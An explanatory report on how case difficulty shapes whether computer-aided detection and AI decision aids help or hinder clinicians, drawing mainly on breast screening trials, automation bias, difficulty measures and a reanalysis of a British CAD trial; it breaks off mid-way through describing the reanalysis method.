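# Case difficulty and whether clinical decision support helps or harms

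## How does a decision aid enter a clinical decision, and what counts as help or harm?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice can range from a mark on an X-ray to a paragraph suggesting a diagnosis, and the clinician can usually ignore it. Researchers normally judge an aid by comparing how often clinicians decide correctly with and without it, averaged over many cases. This average can hide the errors an aid causes if the aid also prevents others. The errors it causes may occur mostly in difficult cases, which are roughly those that many clinicians get wrong on their own.

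Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) since 1998. Screening suits this research because the decision is yes or no, the same people make it hundreds of times a week, and the right answer usually becomes known eventually.

### From image to recall

In England, the health service invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. A mammographer takes two images of each breast. After the woman has gone home, a clinician called a reader interprets the images and decides whether she can return to routine screening or should come back for further tests (a "recall"). Diagnosis comes later, at an assessment clinic, and is based on a physical examination, more imaging and, where needed, a needle biopsy.

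The number of people who read the images depends on the country. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, single reading, in which one person decides, is used mainly in the United States, and double reading is used mostly elsewhere. Under the English programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements*, two people must read every examination. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) points out that the arbitrator can reduce needless recalls but cannot find extra cancers. This follows because a cancer that both readers missed never reaches the arbitrator.

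In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either is suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process, some of whose mammograms were read with AI support. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their case sent to a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have breast cancer. So roughly six in seven recalls were false alarms while the programme was working normally.

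An aid can join this process at several points. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the intended routine for CAD. The reader interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the software and looks at a digitised copy carrying its marks, known as prompts. The reader checks whether any prompt falls on something overlooked, and revises the first opinion if that seems warranted. CAD is therefore intended only to draw attention to things, and the reader still has to decide what a prompted area is.

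The AI system that Eisemann and colleagues studied works at two points. Before reading starts, it adds a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist to the examinations it rates as least suspicious. Later, if the radiologist finds nothing in an examination that the system rates as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI later still. Two readers, and a third if they disagreed, reached a decision without seeing the AI's output. A panel of senior readers reviewed the examination only if the first readers had decided against recall and the AI's output favoured it.

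The aid's position in the workflow limits what can go wrong. In GEMINI, the AI could not directly lead a reader not to recall a woman with cancer, though a reader who knows there is a later check might read less carefully. It could still cause a needless recall. A "normal" tag shown before anyone has looked at the images carries the opposite risk, that a reader will fail to recall a woman with cancer.

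As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and advise against replacing two unaided readers with one reader plus AI. The guideline group rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. Italian medical societies have gone further. Their guidance would let AI determine which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

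### Marks, scores and written advice

Decision aids differ in what they give the clinician. A prompt marks a location and leaves the clinician to judge it. Computer-aided detection (CAD) also produces many prompts. In one earlier study, the product used in the main British trial averaged about two false prompts per case. Readers therefore get used to dismissing prompts and start to find a mammogram without any reassuring.

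A score or a diagnosis gives a judgement on the whole case, such as a probability of cancer. It need not show where the problem is. Unlike CAD, which can leave a case unmarked, it always gives the reader some information, because even a low score indicates that the case looks healthy. Many current products combine location marks and scores. The software in *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* marks locations and scores each lesion and each case.

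The third kind of aid is written advice, such as a drug interaction warning in prescribing software or a language model's account of the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. The reasons given with the advice may help the clinician catch a mistake, or they may make the mistake more persuasive. Errors in written advice are also harder to count, since a paragraph can be right about the disease and wrong about the dose.

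These boundaries describe how the aids are designed to be used, but clinicians do not always follow them. Alberdi and colleagues cite observations of readers who treated a CAD prompt as a reason to recall a patient and the absence of a prompt as a reason not to.

### Measuring a reader's accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity describe a reader's accuracy on cases whose true state has since been established. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that the reader does not recall. A reader can always raise one by letting the other fall. For example, a reader who recalls every woman has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and is useless for telling who has cancer.

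For that reason Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, measure a reader's skill with Youden's index, which they call discriminating ability:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 1 for a reader who makes no mistakes and 0 for one who recalls women with and without cancer at the same rate. It is calculated from readings made without the aid, so it describes the reader alone. Because it gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, it measures skill but provides little information about how much good the reader does.

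The same paper gives a formula that connects these measures to everyday workload:

recall rate = (1 − specificity) + share of cancers × discriminating ability

An invented reader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 has a discriminating ability of 0.76. Breast screening in England found 9 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). If we use that figure as the share of women with cancer, which is slightly too low because it omits missed cancers, the reader recalls 0.04 + 0.009 × 0.76, or about 47 women in 1,000. About 7 of them have cancer and 40 do not.

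Sensitivity is hard to measure in a working screening programme because nobody knows at the time which cancers the readers have missed. Some surface later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The tumour may have been invisible on the images or may have grown since, so an expert has to review the old mammogram to decide whether a reader could have seen it. The English *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* says that interval cancers are inevitable in any screening programme but that services should collect them, partly because they make it possible to estimate the whole programme's sensitivity.

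### Automation bias

Alberdi and colleagues use "automation bias" for cases where people make more errors with a computerised aid than they make on the same task without one. The phrase dates from a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight, which sorted the errors into two types. An error of commission occurs when somebody follows wrong advice. In mammography, for example, the software marks a harmless shadow and the reader recalls the woman because of it. An error of omission occurs when the aid does not flag evidence that is present and the person fails to act, as when the software does not mark a visible cancer and the reader does not recall the woman.

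The label suggests laziness, which may be unfair. If an aid is usually right, it is sensible to give weight to the absence of an alert, though doing so will still produce some errors of omission.

### Help and harm, one case at a time

Suppose the same reader judges the same case twice, once with the aid and once without. The reader may be right both times, wrong both times, right only with the aid (an "aided" decision), or right only without it (a "hindered" decision).

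The decisions that are right with the aid consist of those right both times plus the aided ones. The decisions that are right without it consist of those right both times plus the hindered ones. Subtract, and the shared part drops out. Povyakalo and colleagues write the result as an identity:

P(right with aid) − P(right without aid) = P(aided) − P(hindered)

This applies beyond mammograms and computers. An average difference of zero could mean that the aid changed no decisions, or that it changed many in both directions.

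Here is an invented example with 100 cancers, 60 of them fairly easy to see and 40 harder.

| Reader's decision | Easier cancers | Harder cancers | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Aided | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Hindered | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrong both times | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

The reader recalls 75 of the 100 cancers without the aid (67 + 8) and 75 with it, so a trial that reported only sensitivity would find no effect. Yet the aid changed the reader's decision for 16 women, and for eight of them it turned a found cancer into a missed one.

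Real figures can look similar. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reexamines the British trial, in which 50 readers each judged 60 cancers with and without CAD. Of the 2,988 complete pairs of decisions, 220 had a better decision with CAD and 202 had a worse one, a net gain of 18 decisions, or 0.6 percentage points.

The same reader can make different decisions about the same case on different days. If a reader has a 70% chance of recalling a certain kind of cancer on any given day, and sees 100 such cancers first without an aid and then with one that has no effect, the reader will recall about 21 only with the aid (0.3 × 0.7) and about 21 only without it. The first group would look like help and the second like harm. So neither the 220 and 202 in the trial nor the 8 and 8 in the example prove, by themselves, that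 an aid did anything. Evidence of an effect would be a pattern in which the helped decisions cluster in one kind of case and the hindered ones in another, as in the table. The later reanalysis of the British trial tested for such a pattern by case difficulty and by reader.

Counting is also harder outside a trial, where nobody reads every case both with and without the aid. In the German study, the late alert led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group. This is close to a direct count of the decisions the alert helped, because the radiologist had already judged the images unsuspicious, though the second radiologist might have caught some of the cancers anyway. There is no matching count of cancers that a radiologist would have recalled without the "normal" tag, because the tag appeared before the radiologist formed an opinion. The comparison with women whose images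 were read without AI measures only the net effect.

### The same aid in a different clinic

If the pattern in the table is real, whether the aid helps or harms overall depends on the mix of easier and harder cancers among the patients. The aid has a net gain of 6 in 60 among the easier cancers, or 10 percentage points, and a net loss of 6 in 40 among the harder ones, or 15 points. The gain and loss cancel only because the example has that 60 to 40 split.

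If the same reader uses the same software in a clinic where 80 of every 100 cancers are easier, the aid gains 8 detections among the easier cancers and loses 3 among the harder ones, a net benefit of 5. In a clinic where only 40 are easier, it gains 4 and loses 9, a net harm of 5. In general, sensitivity changes by 10 − 25h percentage points, where h is the share of harder cancers, so the aid lowers sensitivity once h exceeds 0.4.

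This is a serious problem for test sets, because their makers choose the case mix. A third of the 180 cases in the British trial were cancers, compared with roughly one in a hundred in real screening. Twenty of those 60 cancers were interval cancers that readers had originally missed. Povyakalo and colleagues say that the set was not necessarily representative of the screened population. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that other mixes of cases and readers could make the net effect positive, negative or null.

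The sum should also include women without cancer. An aid can prevent a needless recall or cause one, and the identity applies separately to those decisions. With 9 cancers per 1,000 women, a ten-percentage-point rise in sensitivity finds about one extra cancer per 1,000 screened, while a one-point fall in specificity recalls about ten more women without cancer. Judged only by the number of correct decisions, that trade is a clear loss. Most screening programmes probably would not see it that way, because missing a cancer is much worse than a false recall. But false recalls cause anxiety and sometimes lead to a biopsy, and no formula determines how many are acceptable to find one more cancer.

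Reweighting by case mix assumes that a reader treats a hard cancer the same way whether such cancers are common or rare, but Alberdi and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists behave differently when the proportion of diseased cases changes. It also requires knowing in advance which cases are hard.

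## What makes a case difficult, and how is difficulty measured?

A case is difficult when competent readers tend to get it wrong. The tumour may be faint, dense tissue may hide it, a harmless shadow may look like a cancer, or the image may be poor. Researchers cannot observe difficulty directly, so they estimate it from readers' decisions, expert opinion or the image itself. These estimates often differ, and a careless one can by itself produce the pattern researchers are looking for.

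### The share of readers who are wrong

The most direct method is to show a case to many readers without the aid and count the mistakes. For a cancer, this gives

difficulty = readers who did not recall the woman ÷ readers who judged the case

For a woman without cancer, the numerator is the number of readers who recalled her. Povyakalo and colleagues used the version for cancers in their reanalysis of the British trial. The average difficulty of the 60 cancers was 0.24, but few were close to that average. Eighteen of the cancers were recalled by all 50 readers, and 15 were missed by at least half the readers.

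Measuring a case's difficulty by the share of readers who miss the finding requires many readers. Suppose half of all readers would miss a certain cancer. In a panel of 50, the share who miss it will usually be between 0.36 and 0.64. In a panel of five, it will be 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, more than a third of the time.

The panel should also resemble the people who will read such cases in practice, because a cancer that is hard for radiologists in one country can be fairly easy for those in another. In *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets* (2023), Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues gave the same 60 mammograms to 20 radiologists from an Asian country and 16 from a Pacific one, and calculated difficulty separately for each group. They cite earlier research in which Vietnamese radiologists tended to overlook star-shaped tumours, while Australian radiologists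 had more trouble with vague patches of density.

Measured difficulty also depends on what counts as an error. A reader may recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. The formula above counts that as a success, since she gets further tests. Tao and colleagues calculated a second figure for each cancer, counting readers as wrong unless they marked a point within 250 pixels of the tumour.

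### Disagreement between readers

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, or finding out would take years. Researchers may then use disagreement between readers as a stand-in for difficulty. For a yes-or-no decision the two are related by simple arithmetic. If a share d of readers is wrong, the chance that two randomly chosen readers disagree is

disagreement = 2 × d × (1 − d)

The probability that two randomly chosen readers disagree is highest, at 0.5, when half of the readers are wrong. It is 0.18 whether a tenth or nine tenths of them are wrong, so disagreement cannot distinguish a cancer that nearly everybody finds from one that nearly everybody misses.

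Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with 2 to 36 people reading each shared image. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but only 0.30 for pneumonia. It was lowest, at 0.23, for the catch-all label "pleural other", which the paper attributes to readers' tendency to write "thickening" or "plaques" instead of the umbrella term. Because this disagreement is about wording, the images themselves may be easy to read.

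For 300 of the images, Sharma and colleagues also calculated the share of readers who disagreed about each finding. Pneumothorax had the highest share of the nine findings listed, 37.6%, compared with 32.6% for pneumonia. Pneumothorax is therefore the finding readers agreed on most by one statistic and least by the other. Differences in the image sets and calculations may explain some of this, but the two statistics can hardly both be good measures of difficulty. Both probably also understate disagreement, because readers could open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and the median reading took more than five.

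### Expert ratings

Asking experts is quicker than assembling a large panel. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, checked how well it works. As part of an experiment on wrong computer prompts, 19 readers had judged 60 cases without an aid, 30 of which were cancers. Six of the most senior or experienced readers later rated each cancer on the technical quality of the films, the density of the breast, and how hard the signs were to detect and to interpret. They also estimated what proportion of readers would recall each woman. Their average estimates correlated 0.843 with the number of readers who had recalled her.

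This is a high correlation, but the judges knew where each cancer was and what type it was, and they could look up their own earlier decisions. They were also six of the 19 readers whose recalls they were estimating, so they were partly predicting their own decisions. The correlation also shows only that they put the cancers in roughly the right order, not whether their estimates were too high or too low overall.

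Readers who do not have the answers seem to judge difficulty much less well. In the same project, 20 other readers saw the 60 cases with CAD output. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, eight thought the cases were as easy as those in the earlier British trial, or easier, when they were considerably harder. CAD left many of the cancers unmarked, which may have made the set look easier than it was. Still, a clinic that wants to treat hard cases differently has to recognise them before anyone knows the diagnosis, and the judges' result is not evidence that experts can do this.

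### Placing cases and readers on one scale

The share of readers who are wrong depends on who the readers are. Educational testing has a well-known way round this, the item response model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. The simplest version is the Rasch model. The formula, as *A scrutiny of the relationship between cognitive load and difficulty estimates* gives it, is

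P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the person's ability and δ is the difficulty of the case. Both are on the same scale, whose units are logits (logarithms of odds). If ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance of being right. To fit the model, software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of right and wrong answers.

In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) applied the model to 234 ankle X-rays of children. Their 130 participants, two thirds of them medical students, judged whether each X-ray was normal. The median difficulty was −0.58 logits for the normal X-rays and +0.99 for the abnormal ones. Putting these values into the formula gives the following chances of a correct answer.

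| Participant's ability | Typical normal X-ray | Typical abnormal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 27% |
| +1 | 83% | 50% |
| +2 | 93% | 73% |

On average, the participants were right about 76% of the normal X-rays and 52% of the abnormal ones, close to the figures in the middle row.

The model is most useful when different people read different cases, as in this study, where only 48 of the participants finished all 234 X-rays. Suppose 60% of students get one X-ray wrong and 30% of radiologists get another wrong. If the radiologists' ability is 1.25 logits higher than the students', the two X-rays are equally difficult, even though the first has twice the error rate.

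The results still depend on how researchers score the answers. In this study, participants had to identify an abnormal X-ray as abnormal and also mark the right region, but for a normal X-ray they only had to answer "normal". Some of the gap between +0.99 and −0.58 must come from that rule. Participants also learned the correct answer after every case, so their ability presumably rose during the study, while the model treats it as fixed.

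The Rasch model also assumes that every case separates strong readers from weak ones equally well, and it has no term for guessing, although random guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. *Development of the Biological Variation In Experimental Design And Analysis (BioVEDA) assessment* describes other item response models that can allow for guessing and for differences in how well cases separate readers. A case that everyone gets right is also a problem, because its difficulty on the logit scale is minus infinity. This would have affected 18 of the 60 cancers in the British trial.

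Specialists disagree about how much data the model needs. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025), which analysed school test questions, dropped every question with fewer than 100 responses. *The Measurement Properties and Acceptability of a New Parent–Infant Bonding Tool* mentions recommendations ranging from 30 to about 200 respondents. Boutis and colleagues had about 71 ratings per X-ray, and the British trial had 50 readers.

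### Image features, reading time and confidence

An image-based measure of difficulty has the advantage of being available before anyone reads the case. Among the normal ankle X-rays, those of younger children were harder, as were those showing a secondary ossification centre, a separate island of growing bone that can look like a broken-off fragment. The presence of such a centre added 0.84 logits to the difficulty.

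Tao and colleagues tried to predict difficulty from 203 measures of brightness and texture in their mammograms. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The AUC for predicting which cancer-free mammograms would cause false recalls averaged 0.90 in one group of radiologists and 0.75 in the other. It averaged 0.66 and 0.73 for missed cancers, and 0.45 and 0.60, close to guessing, for marking the wrong place. The task was also easier than the real one because the researchers had removed the cases of middling difficulty. They had started with only 20 cancers.

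A feature that seems likely to make a case difficult can matter less than expected. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* includes tumours of up to 2 cm among its "challenging" subgroups, but radiologists working without AI distinguished them from harmless lumps about as well as they did tumours of 2 to 5 cm (AUC 0.889 and 0.891). They were somewhat more likely to miss the smaller tumours, with a sensitivity of 92.1%, compared with 96.2% for the larger ones.

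Reading time and confidence did not reflect difficulty in the ankle study, although people might be expected to slow down and hesitate over hard cases. Participants were right far less often about abnormal X-rays than normal ones, but they spent 28 seconds on the abnormal ones and 27 on the normal ones. They chose "definitely" over "probably" for 34% of the abnormal X-rays and 30% of the normal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

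Sharma and colleagues looked for hedging words such as "may" and "likely" in what their readers said aloud. Readers hedged in 84% of readings of poor-quality images and 44% of readings of good ones, so hedging does carry some information. They also hedged often about pneumonia, on which kappa was low. But they hedged in only half of the readings that mentioned an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the heart and the structures around it), although kappa for that finding was 0.36, so readers can disagree with each other while all sounding sure. Overall, 54% of readings were either confident and matched the original report or hedged and did not match it, which is barely better than a coin toss. In these comparisons, the judges' estimates follow readers' errors much more closely than time or confidence does.

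### Hard for people and hard for a machine

All of these measures describe how difficult a case is for people. Older mammography software did tend to fail on the cancers that readers missed, but whether the same cases are hard for the aid has to be tested for each one. Researchers can easily assume so by accident when they sort cases by human error and then discuss "hard cases" in general.

*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* compared human experts with ChatGPT and Gemini at diagnosing diseases of the mouth. The AI was furthest behind on cases classed as straightforward, where the experts' first answer was right 89% of the time and the AI's was right 43% to 68% of the time, depending on the prompt. On the hardest cases, the experts were right 25% of the time and the AI 25% to 33%.

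The chest X-ray data suggest something similar. Sharma and colleagues compared disagreement among people with disagreement between people and three AI models from early 2026. The overall rates were almost identical, at 31.8% and 32.3% respectively, but the rates for individual findings did not match. People disagreed with each other least about whether an X-ray was free of findings, and the models differed from people most on that same question. Across the nine findings, the rank correlation between the two kinds of disagreement was about −0.45. Nine findings are too few to show that the relationship is negative, and the two rates come from different sets of images, but there is no sign here that people and models have difficulty with the same findings.

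Difficulty can also be estimated from a model's uncertainty. Most image classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and researchers treat a spread of probabilities over several answers as uncertainty. Some systems use this uncertainty to decide which cases a person should see. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether eight models were uncertain about the same images that people disagreed on. The correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for small pictures of animals and vehicles, and from 0.41 to 0.55 for facial expressions. People disagreed on 6,435 of the 10,000 animal and vehicle pictures, and all eight models gave the same answer on 5,044 of those.

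Singh and Pakrashi count those 5,044 pictures as a failure because people would have wanted a second opinion and the models' output gave no sign that one was needed. But the models' shared answer was wrong on only eight of them, so it is not obvious that the models should have been less certain. A picture also counted as divisive if just one of about 50 people disagreed with the rest. The concern is stronger for the faces, where the models agreed on 1,195 images that divided people and were wrong about 103. Singh and Pakrashi reply that in real use nobody knows in advance which confident answers are right.

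A model's uncertainty may be a better guide to its own difficulties. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a model that outlined structures in retinal images had an average uncertainty of 0.019 on the image it outlined worst and 0.007 on the one it outlined best, though the comparison lists only five images. Outside medicine, *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 indicators of difficulty across 29 models and found that human-based and model-based measures need not agree.

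### Wrong labels and invisible disease

Researchers judge readers against a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. If the label is wrong, good readers appear to make mistakes and an easy case looks very hard. Biopsy results protect against this for cancers, but for chest X-rays there is often nothing better than another radiologist's opinion. In the *CheXthought* data, readers agreed closely about pneumothorax, as the high kappa shows, yet they mentioned it in only 55% of the readings for which the original report recorded it. A label is worth rechecking when readers agree with each other but not with the label, or when strong readers get the case wrong more often than weak ones.

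Small choices about the label can also change results. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI. The labels came from five experts who each gave a probability for every finding. When the reference was the mean of the five probabilities, radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from AI. When it was the median, they gained 0.48 points less, a difference almost a third smaller.

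A case can be correctly labelled as diseased even if the disease is not visible. For seven of the 30 cancers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, at least three of the six judges thought that almost nobody would recall the patient. For five of these, at least two judges could not see the cancer even when they used a magnifying glass and knew where to look. The researchers classed six of the seven as probably occult, meaning undetectable on a mammogram. When they counted those six as normal cases, the unaided readers' average sensitivity rose from 68% to 73%.

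It can be hard to tell an invisible cancer from one that is very hard to see, though. All 20 readers who had CAD output missed the same two of the seven cancers, but of the 19 unaided readers, six recalled one of these women and four recalled the other. The unaided readers also recalled about 14% of the women without cancer, which for 19 readers would be two or three recalls per case. Some of the readers who recalled the two women with missed cancers may have seen the tumour, and others may have recalled them for the wrong reason.

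In a study of decision aids, cancers that are invisible on the images end up in the hardest group. If that group shows no benefit, the aid may be bad at hard cases, or the images may contain no detectable sign of cancer.

### Using the same decisions twice

A less obvious error arises when researchers estimate difficulty from the same decisions they use to measure the aid's effect. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally hard cancers, any reader has a 30% chance of missing each one. Five readers judge every cancer without an aid. By luck alone, about 163 cancers will have at least three misses and about 168 will have none. A researcher calls these groups "hard" and "easy", and the same readers judge all the cancers again with an aid that does nothing. They now miss about 30% in both groups. The miss rate seems to have fallen from 64% to 30% in the "hard" group and risen from 0% to 30% in the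 "easy" group.

A result that was extreme partly by luck tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean. It makes a useless aid look helpful on hard cases and harmful on easy ones. When researchers sort readers by ability, it also makes the aid look helpful to the weakest readers and harmful to the best.

The remedy is to use separate data for the two jobs. In the example, five readers could supply the difficulty estimates and another five could supply the comparison with and without the aid. The second five would miss about 30% of the "hard" cancers both times, and the false effect would vanish. If there are too few readers to split, a researcher can leave out one at a time:

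difficulty of case i for reader j = share of the other unaided readers who were wrong about case i

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 radiologists and 324 patients to test whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI gained more from having it. When they measured unaided error and gain on the same patients, each extra point of error went with a highly significant extra gain of 0.36 points, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients for the two measurements. Martin used the leave-one-out method on a larger version of the same data, calculating each radiologist's accuracy from all patients except the one in question.

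Splitting the data leaves less in each half, so the estimates of difficulty or ability are noisier, and noise in a predictor makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. Yu and colleagues corrected for this.

Some studies cannot avoid the overlap completely. The British trial used the unaided decisions of the same 50 readers to measure the difficulty of each cancer and the ability of each reader, and as the baseline for judging the aid. With 50 readers, luck affects the measured difficulty of a cancer much less than in the example with five. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* included the five radiologists who rated the difficulty of its test sets among the readers it analysed, but they made up less than 0.56% of the sample, so the bias was probably tiny.

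### Difficulty in a test set and in a clinic

Even a careful estimate of difficulty depends on the conditions in which people read the cases. Boutis and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers found a lung nodule harder to spot when its X-ray was mixed in with a large number of normal ones. The image was the same, but the readers had less reason to expect a nodule. Conversely, the high share of cancers in a mammography test set may make readers readier to recall patients, so the cancers seem easier than in practice and the healthy cases harder. Alberdi and colleagues mention a study that found only a low correlation between mammogram readers' accuracy in tests and in the clinic.

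Labels like "hard" also depend on which other cases are in the set. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* ranked 361 normal mammograms by the share of readers who had wrongly reported cancer, and called roughly the top third difficult. That rule would label about a third of any set difficult, even if all its cases were easy.

Other researchers choose hard cases on purpose. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* classed 932 of 3,623 strokes as challenging and selected 130 of them for its reader study. AI raised the readers' average AUC on the test set from 0.85 to 0.93. But this gain on challenging cases may not carry over to the other three quarters of strokes, where AI may help readers less or make them less accurate.

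## Which mammogram readers did computer prompts help, and on which cancers?

In one British trial, 50 readers each judged the same 180 cases with and without CAD, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, found that prompts made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo and colleagues later reanalysed the decisions about cancers and concluded that prompts had slightly helped most readers with the easier cancers but had made the most skilled readers considerably worse at the harder ones. The gain is fairly believable, but there is much less evidence for the loss, which is the more interesting finding.

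### The British trial

The trial ran at five English screening centres from January 2001 to July 2002. The readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reports that they all worked in the national screening programme and read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, but had no experience of CAD. They received training on the software first. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* adds that they knew the study was about CAD but were not told in detail about the implications of their choices.

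The 180 cases consisted of 120 women without cancer, 40 with cancers found at screening, and 20 with interval cancers. In both conditions, readers saw the films on a viewer, along with a paper printout of the digitised images. The printout carried prompts only with CAD. Each reader started with a randomly chosen condition, so any benefit from seeing a case a second time should have been about equal in both.

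The 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. Radiographers did not gain more than radiologists, though one might have expected them to. The interval for their sensitivity was 71% to 81% without CAD and 69% to 79% with it. Taylor and colleagues reported no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

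They then ran a second study, with 35 readers and 120 cases, which they designed to favour CAD. Each of its 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software prompted. Sensitivity rose from 78% without prompts to 81% with them, just short of statistical significance. One reader's miss is weak evidence that a cancer is difficult for others, and the readers in this study found 78% of the cancers without help, about the same share as in the main trial. The cancers were therefore not especially hard on average, so the result doesn't show that correctly placed prompts help with hard cancers.

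Taylor and colleagues concluded that CAD would raise the cost of screening without an established benefit. They suggested three reasons: the software produced too many false prompts, it was poor at finding subtle cancers, and a prompt could not help a reader decide what a suspicious area was. They also thought readers might make better use of prompts after using them for longer.

### Did the readers ignore the prompts?

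If readers had learned to ignore CAD because it was so often wrong, it would have had no effect on anyone. Alberdi and colleagues tested this explanation in 2005, using the trial's raw data.

They first worked out how much CAD could have achieved. Without it, readers failed to recall a woman with cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions. In 314 of those, the software had prompted the cancer correctly, meaning that at least one prompt fell on it. If every one of those prompts had led to a recall, and nothing else had changed, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. The actual rise was about 0.6 points. (The counts put average sensitivity at about 75%, slightly below the interval in the trial's own report, so the two teams may have handled some decisions differently.)

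Alberdi and colleagues then looked only at decisions that differed between the two conditions and sorted them by whether the software's output was correct.

| Type of case | Decision better with CAD | Decision worse with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | 147 | 113 |
| Cancer, not correctly prompted | 73 | 89 |
| No cancer, no prompts | 103 | 42 |
| No cancer, at least one false prompt | 443 | 495 |

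The balance between better and worse decisions differed depending on whether the software was right or wrong. If readers had ignored the prompts, it should have been the same. For cancers, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.03 by Fisher's exact test. That test treats all 422 changed decisions about cancers as independent, but they came from only 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the evidence is weaker than 0.03 suggests.

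The evidence from women without cancer is much stronger. Only 21 of the 120 had mammograms with no prompts. Readers needlessly recalled these 21 women 15.5% of the time without CAD and 9.7% with it, so they evidently noticed when the printout showed no prompts.

In a 2004 study, the same team compared each cancer's difficulty with and without CAD. Cancers missed by fewer than about 60% of readers tended to become easier to detect with CAD, while those missed by more tended to become harder. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because it would have produced the opposite pattern.

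A 2006 analysis also took the reader's skill into account. In a later handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues argue that the extra misses on hard cancers must have come from the more sensitive readers, since the less sensitive ones were very unlikely to find those cancers anyway. This conclusion seems premature. In counts published in 2013, which sort readers by discriminating ability instead of sensitivity, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 29% of the hard cancers without CAD. That gave them 193 correct decisions that CAD could have reversed, compared with 36 for the other six readers.

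### How the reanalysis worked

The 2013 paper put difficulty and skill into a single analysis. Povyakalo and colleagues assumed that each reader had some probability of recalling each cancer, which could be anything between 0 and 1 and could change when the reader had CAD. They tried to estimate that probability from two numbers:

- *d*, the difficulty of the cancer without CAD
- *s*, the reader's discriminating ability without CAD, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57

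Both numbers first went through a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

x′ = log[(x + 0.5/k) ÷ (1 − x + 0.5/k)]

Here k is the number of readers or cases. Nobody missed 18 of the cancers, and without the small term 0.5/k their difficulty would be minus infinity.

The researchers did not decide in advance how difficulty and ability should affect recall. They gave the software a list of candidate terms, namely d′ and s′, their squares and cubes, and several products of the two. The software started with a constant, then repeatedly added the most informative term and removed any that had stopped being useful. This is stepwise regression. To judge whether a term was worth including, it used the Akaike information criterion:

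AIC = deviance + 2 × number of parameters + constant

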